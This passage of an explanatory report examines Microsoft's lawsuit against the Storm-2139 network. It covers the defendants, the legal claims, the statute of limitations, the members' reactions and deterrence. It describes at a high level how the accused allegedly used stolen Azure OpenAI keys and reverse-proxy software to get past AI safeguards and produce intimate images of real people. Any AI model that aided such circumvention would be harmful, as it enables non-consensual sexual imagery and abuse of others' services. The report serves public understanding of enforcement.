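All seven claims are over Microsoft's own computers, software, brand and contracts, and any damages would go to Microsoft. None is for the celebrities whose likenesses the defendants allegedly used. The intimate images matter legally because they broke Microsoft's terms of use and, in the trademark claim, because Microsoft's name was attached to them.

This is because Microsoft is the one suing, and a company generally can't claim for someone else's injury. An injunction could still protect the people depicted by making further images harder to produce. But they are not parties to the case and have no say in whether Microsoft settles or drops it. Microsoft doesn't say in either of its posts whether it told them about the images.

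The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, gives people in their position some help. It makes it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not prohibit making an image and keeping it private, and it gives victims no new right to sue. Its criminal penalties can't apply to anything the defendants published in 2024, but a person depicted can request removal of an old image that is still online.

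## Who was named, and what did enforcement achieve?

Microsoft amended its complaint in February 2025 to name four people it accuses of building or running the tools: Arian Yadegarnia, Alan Krysiak, Ricky Yuen and Phát Phùng Tấn. No public ruling has decided whether the allegations are true. Microsoft says only that each "appears to reside" in a particular place.

### The people Microsoft is suing

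Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia, in Iran, controlled the web page and code repository that distributed de3u, the image-making program, and had access to stolen Azure keys. Krysiak, in the United Kingdom, and Tấn, in Vietnam, allegedly had stolen credentials, proxy domains, and versions of the reverse proxy that worked with Azure OpenAI and several other companies' AI services. Microsoft's complaint describes the two in almost the same words, but its slides on NCSL's website distinguish between someone who managed the web pages leading to the proxies and someone who operated a particular proxy. These are probably Krysiak and Tấn.

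Yuen, in Hong Kong, allegedly adapted the reverse proxy for Google's cloud and had what appeared to be stolen Google credentials. Microsoft does not accuse Yuen of accessing Azure, so Yuen faces only two of the seven claims.

| Claim | Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Tấn and Doe 3 | Yuen | Does 4–7 | Does 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access (CFAA) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Circumventing access controls (DMCA) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
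| Trafficking in circumvention tools (DMCA) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| False designation of origin (Lanham Act) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Racketeering (RICO) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trespass to chattels | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tortious interference with contract | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The users Microsoft accuses of making intimate images are Does 4 to 7. Microsoft does not accuse Does 8 to 10 of making anything prohibited, which is presumably why it leaves them out of the trademark and racketeering claims.

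The trafficking claim looks weaker against Yuen than against the others. Microsoft has to show that Yuen supplied technology designed to get around Microsoft's own access controls, but the only version of the proxy that Microsoft links to Yuen in the complaint was built for Google's cloud. In the slides, Microsoft credits one developer, evidently Yuen, with contributing to the shared proxy software as well as making it work with Google, which helps its case a little. Microsoft would still need evidence that those contributions helped people get into Azure.

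Microsoft brings all seven claims against Doe 3, who it says appears to live in Austria and was associated with the .net site in the alleged scheme. But the title of the amended complaint lists only the four named people and Does 4 to 10. Federal rules require the title to name every party, so the omission is probably a drafting mistake. The document contains other mistakes, including a signature date of February 2024, ten months before the lawsuit began. If Doe 3 counts, the suit now has twelve defendants, two more than it started with.

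Microsoft knows Does 4 to 7 only by their online aliases. It says Does 8, 9 and 10 appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. According to SecurityWeek, the wider group of users also included people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Turkey.

Microsoft has published little evidence that the four aliases belong to the four people it named. For Yadegarnia, Masada's second post shows forum users discussing the developer's real name and a screenshot of a professional profile under that name, but it has nothing comparable for the other three. Microsoft may well have stronger evidence, since the court let it demand records from other companies early in the case, but outsiders can't check whether the names are right. A mistake would seriously harm anyone wrongly linked to sexual images of real people.

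### Why two people in the United States remain unnamed

Microsoft says it has identified Doe 2 as a person in Illinois who had access to the reverse proxy software. It dropped its claims against Doe 2 "without prejudice", which means it may bring them again. Microsoft says in the complaint that it did so to avoid complications if civil and criminal cases ran at the same time.

Such complications are common. A person who may face prosecution can refuse to answer questions in a civil suit, and a judge may pause the suit until the criminal case is over. Civil discovery can also reveal evidence to a suspect before prosecutors are ready to disclose it. Removing Doe 2 lowered the risk that one possible prosecution would delay Microsoft's case against the other defendants.

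It also removed one of the people a Virginia court could most easily have reached. The remaining developers all appear to live abroad, where an American judgment is harder to enforce.

Microsoft withheld the name of a second American, in Florida, for a similar reason. The complaint doesn't mention Florida, so it is unclear which of the Does this person was, if any. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* attributes the secrecy to "pending criminal investigations", but Microsoft referred only to potential ones. In February 2025, Microsoft was still preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and other countries.

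Microsoft probably now has fewer claims it can bring if it sues Doe 2 again. A victim has two years to sue under the CFAA, counted from the act or from discovery of the damage, and Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. Unless Doe 2 agreed to extend the deadline, the CFAA claim has probably expired. Microsoft has four years to bring a RICO claim, and its complaint still lists Doe 2 as a member of the alleged racketeering enterprise. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, which gives them until 2029 for conduct in the summer of 2024.

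### How the network reacted

Microsoft was watching the group's communication channels when the court filings became public on 10 January 2025. In his second post, Masada wrote that members speculated about who the Does were and what might happen to them. Some posted the names, personal information and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. One anonymous poster collected the lawyers' work profiles and took their contact details from the court documents.

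The lawyers also received emails, including several from suspected members who blamed others. In one, sent the day after the unsealing, the sender told the lawyers to look for a person using the alias that Microsoft attributes to Krysiak. The sender of a longer message accused several people of selling Azure access through a proxy with more than 3,500 users. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* reports that this sender also pointed to a chat server, allegedly run by Krysiak, where access cost over $100.

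Nobody has publicly verified the figure of 3,500 users. It comes from a message that Microsoft printed as an example of members turning on one another, and Microsoft's complaint gives no count of users. The sender wanted Microsoft to pursue someone else and so had a reason to exaggerate. Even if the number is right, it doesn't show how many of those people used Azure or made prohibited images.

In the same message, the sender wrote, "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything," and called the sellers "the real enterprise". The sender may have been lying to protect friends. But if the claim is true, the people Microsoft first sued and the people selling access may have been separate groups that used the same open-source software, and Microsoft would find it harder to prove that they formed one racketeering enterprise. Microsoft has so far offered limited evidence of personal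 ties, alleging in the complaint that "at least two" of the defendants are known associates.

The emails may also have helped Microsoft decide whom to name. The long message contained accusations against people using the aliases that Microsoft attributes to Krysiak and Tấn, and Microsoft named both less than seven weeks later. Microsoft may already have known about them, since The Record reports that it counted all six developers, including the two Americans, among the ten people it originally sued. But in the amended complaint, Microsoft matches only one of the four named people, Yadegarnia, to an original Doe number.

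The lawsuit's clearest result is that Microsoft learned who some of the accused were. In December 2024, it had only placeholders for ten defendants. Ten weeks later it had four names and said it also knew the identities of two people in the United States. Microsoft credits early discovery and the seizure of the website, which it says in its slides provided more evidence. The publicity probably also helped by prompting people to write to Microsoft's lawyers.

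### Did the lawsuit deter anyone?

Masada concluded that the reaction showed that legal action can have "a powerful deterrent impact" on a network's members. This is plausible, because sellers of stolen access depend on buyers and partners who won't expose them, and people who have started informing on each other will find it harder to work together.

But the reaction shows only that members were worried about the lawsuit, not that they stopped. Some published the lawyers' personal details, which looks more like retaliation than giving up. Those who sent tips may have been competitors trying to use Microsoft against their rivals.

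The dates also make it difficult to credit the lawsuit with ending the known abuse, because Microsoft attributes that to the replacement of the stolen keys, some three months before it sued. Microsoft predicted that the defendants would probably start again if they obtained more keys, which suggests that they stopped because they lacked keys, not because they were deterred. It filed that prediction on the same day that Masada wrote about deterrence. A plaintiff asking for an injunction has to argue that the threat continues, so the prediction may be overstated too.

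The website seizure could have made a return harder, because the group would have had to rebuild part of its system. Microsoft goes further in its list of operations, claiming that it "severed the group's revenue streams", but it has never published an estimate of that revenue. The seizure also could not remove the copies of de3u that people had already downloaded, or stop them from setting up the open-source proxy elsewhere. In the amended complaint, written after the seizure, Microsoft still says that Yuen's version is on GitHub, a code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. Microsoft may have left the code there as evidence, or the wording may have been out of date.

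No public figures compare the level of abuse before and after the lawsuit. Microsoft could produce them, since it runs the service and could count the requests made with keys it later found to be stolen. It did report such a figure for Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft reports that its action against the group reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of going to court, because Microsoft introduced AI-based detection as part of the same operation.

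The lawsuit could also deter people outside the network from trying something similar, but there is little sign of this in the wider market. Google's threat report found that underground demand for stolen AI accounts rose sharply during 2026, more than a year after Microsoft published the four names. Demand might have risen faster without the lawsuit, but nobody has measured that.

### Where the case stands

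As of December 2026, there is no public report of a default or final judgment in the case, or of any related criminal charge or arrest. There is also no public confirmation that Microsoft sent the criminal referrals it was preparing.

The public version of the amended complaint was a proposed one, which Microsoft needed the court's permission to file. The court probably accepted it. Microsoft originally sued Does 1 to 10, but Law360 now lists the case under "Does 4-10", which matches the end of the amended complaint's title. But Law360's page only summarizes the docket, so it could easily omit a routine step, such as a clerk's note that a defendant had failed to respond.

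Lawsuits like this usually end without a trial. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a notice to five unidentified people accused of running password-stealing software, shows how the process starts. The court allowed Microsoft to notify them electronically, including through a web page. The defendants had 21 days to respond, or the court could enter a default judgment against them.

The Virginia court has ended Microsoft cases this way before. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unidentified defendants. Microsoft filed that case in December 2019 against a group it linked to North Korea. The same court entered a default judgment against a named person in *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), so it can also rule against a named defendant who doesn't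 cooperate. The Storm-2139 case has already lasted almost two years, longer than the North Korea case, which took less than a year and a half.

Naming the defendants may have contributed to the delay. A plaintiff who knows a defendant's address abroad often has to deliver the papers through that country's authorities under the Hague Service Convention, which can take months. The convention covers the United Kingdom, Vietnam and Hong Kong, but not Iran. Nothing public shows whether it has delayed this case.

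A default judgment would give Microsoft a permanent injunction, but it would be a weak test of its legal arguments. When a defendant doesn't appear, the court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and decides only whether they support the claims. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, Microsoft's case against the Necurs botnet, no defendant appeared, and a federal court in New York found that Microsoft had established the elements of its claims, including those under the CFAA and the Lanham Act. A similar ruling here would give other courts little guidance on whether using a stolen key counts as circumvention.

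Foreign defendants do sometimes appear in court. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* describes a case Google brought in 2021 against two people it accused of running a botnet. When they failed to respond, the clerk entered a default. They then persuaded the judge to set it aside, arguing that Google had not properly served them and that the court lacked jurisdiction over them. They later failed to cooperate with discovery, and the judge entered a default judgment against them. If one of the people Microsoft named made the same arguments and cooperated with discovery, the court would have to examine Microsoft's claims much more closely.

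### Other cases and other companies

Two of the DCU's recent cases have led to arrests or prison sentences, according to Microsoft. In November 2024, the DCU acted against Fake ONNX, Microsoft's name for a group that sold password-stealing kits. Fifteen months later, Egypt's Economic Court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000. In September 2025, Microsoft seized 338 domains from RaccoonO365, a similar business whose kits had been used to steal at least 5,000 Microsoft login credentials in 94 countries. Arrests in Nigeria followed that December.

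The Storm-2139 defendants are harder to prosecute together because they appear to be in several countries. The United States has an extradition treaty with the United Kingdom but none with Iran or Vietnam, and it suspended its arrangement with Hong Kong in 2020. A local prosecutor could still bring a case, as happened in Egypt, but would have to be willing to do so when the stolen service belonged to American companies and the people in the images might live anywhere.

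The lack of reported arrests is also normal for the DCU. Microsoft lists 13 operations from April 2022 to June 2026 and mentions arrests or sentences in only those two. On the DCU's page, Microsoft says the unit's cooperation with police has led to more than 780 arrests worldwide. That total includes arrests from work against large networks such as the ransomware group REvil, and Microsoft doesn't say how many followed a civil lawsuit.

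There is no public report of another AI provider suing in 2025 or 2026 over stolen keys and bypassed safeguards on a hosted model. Google has used civil lawsuits against botnets. It may also have a grievance here, because Microsoft alleges that Yuen's software used stolen Google credentials. But Google has not joined the Storm-2139 case as a plaintiff, and Microsoft can't recover Google's losses.
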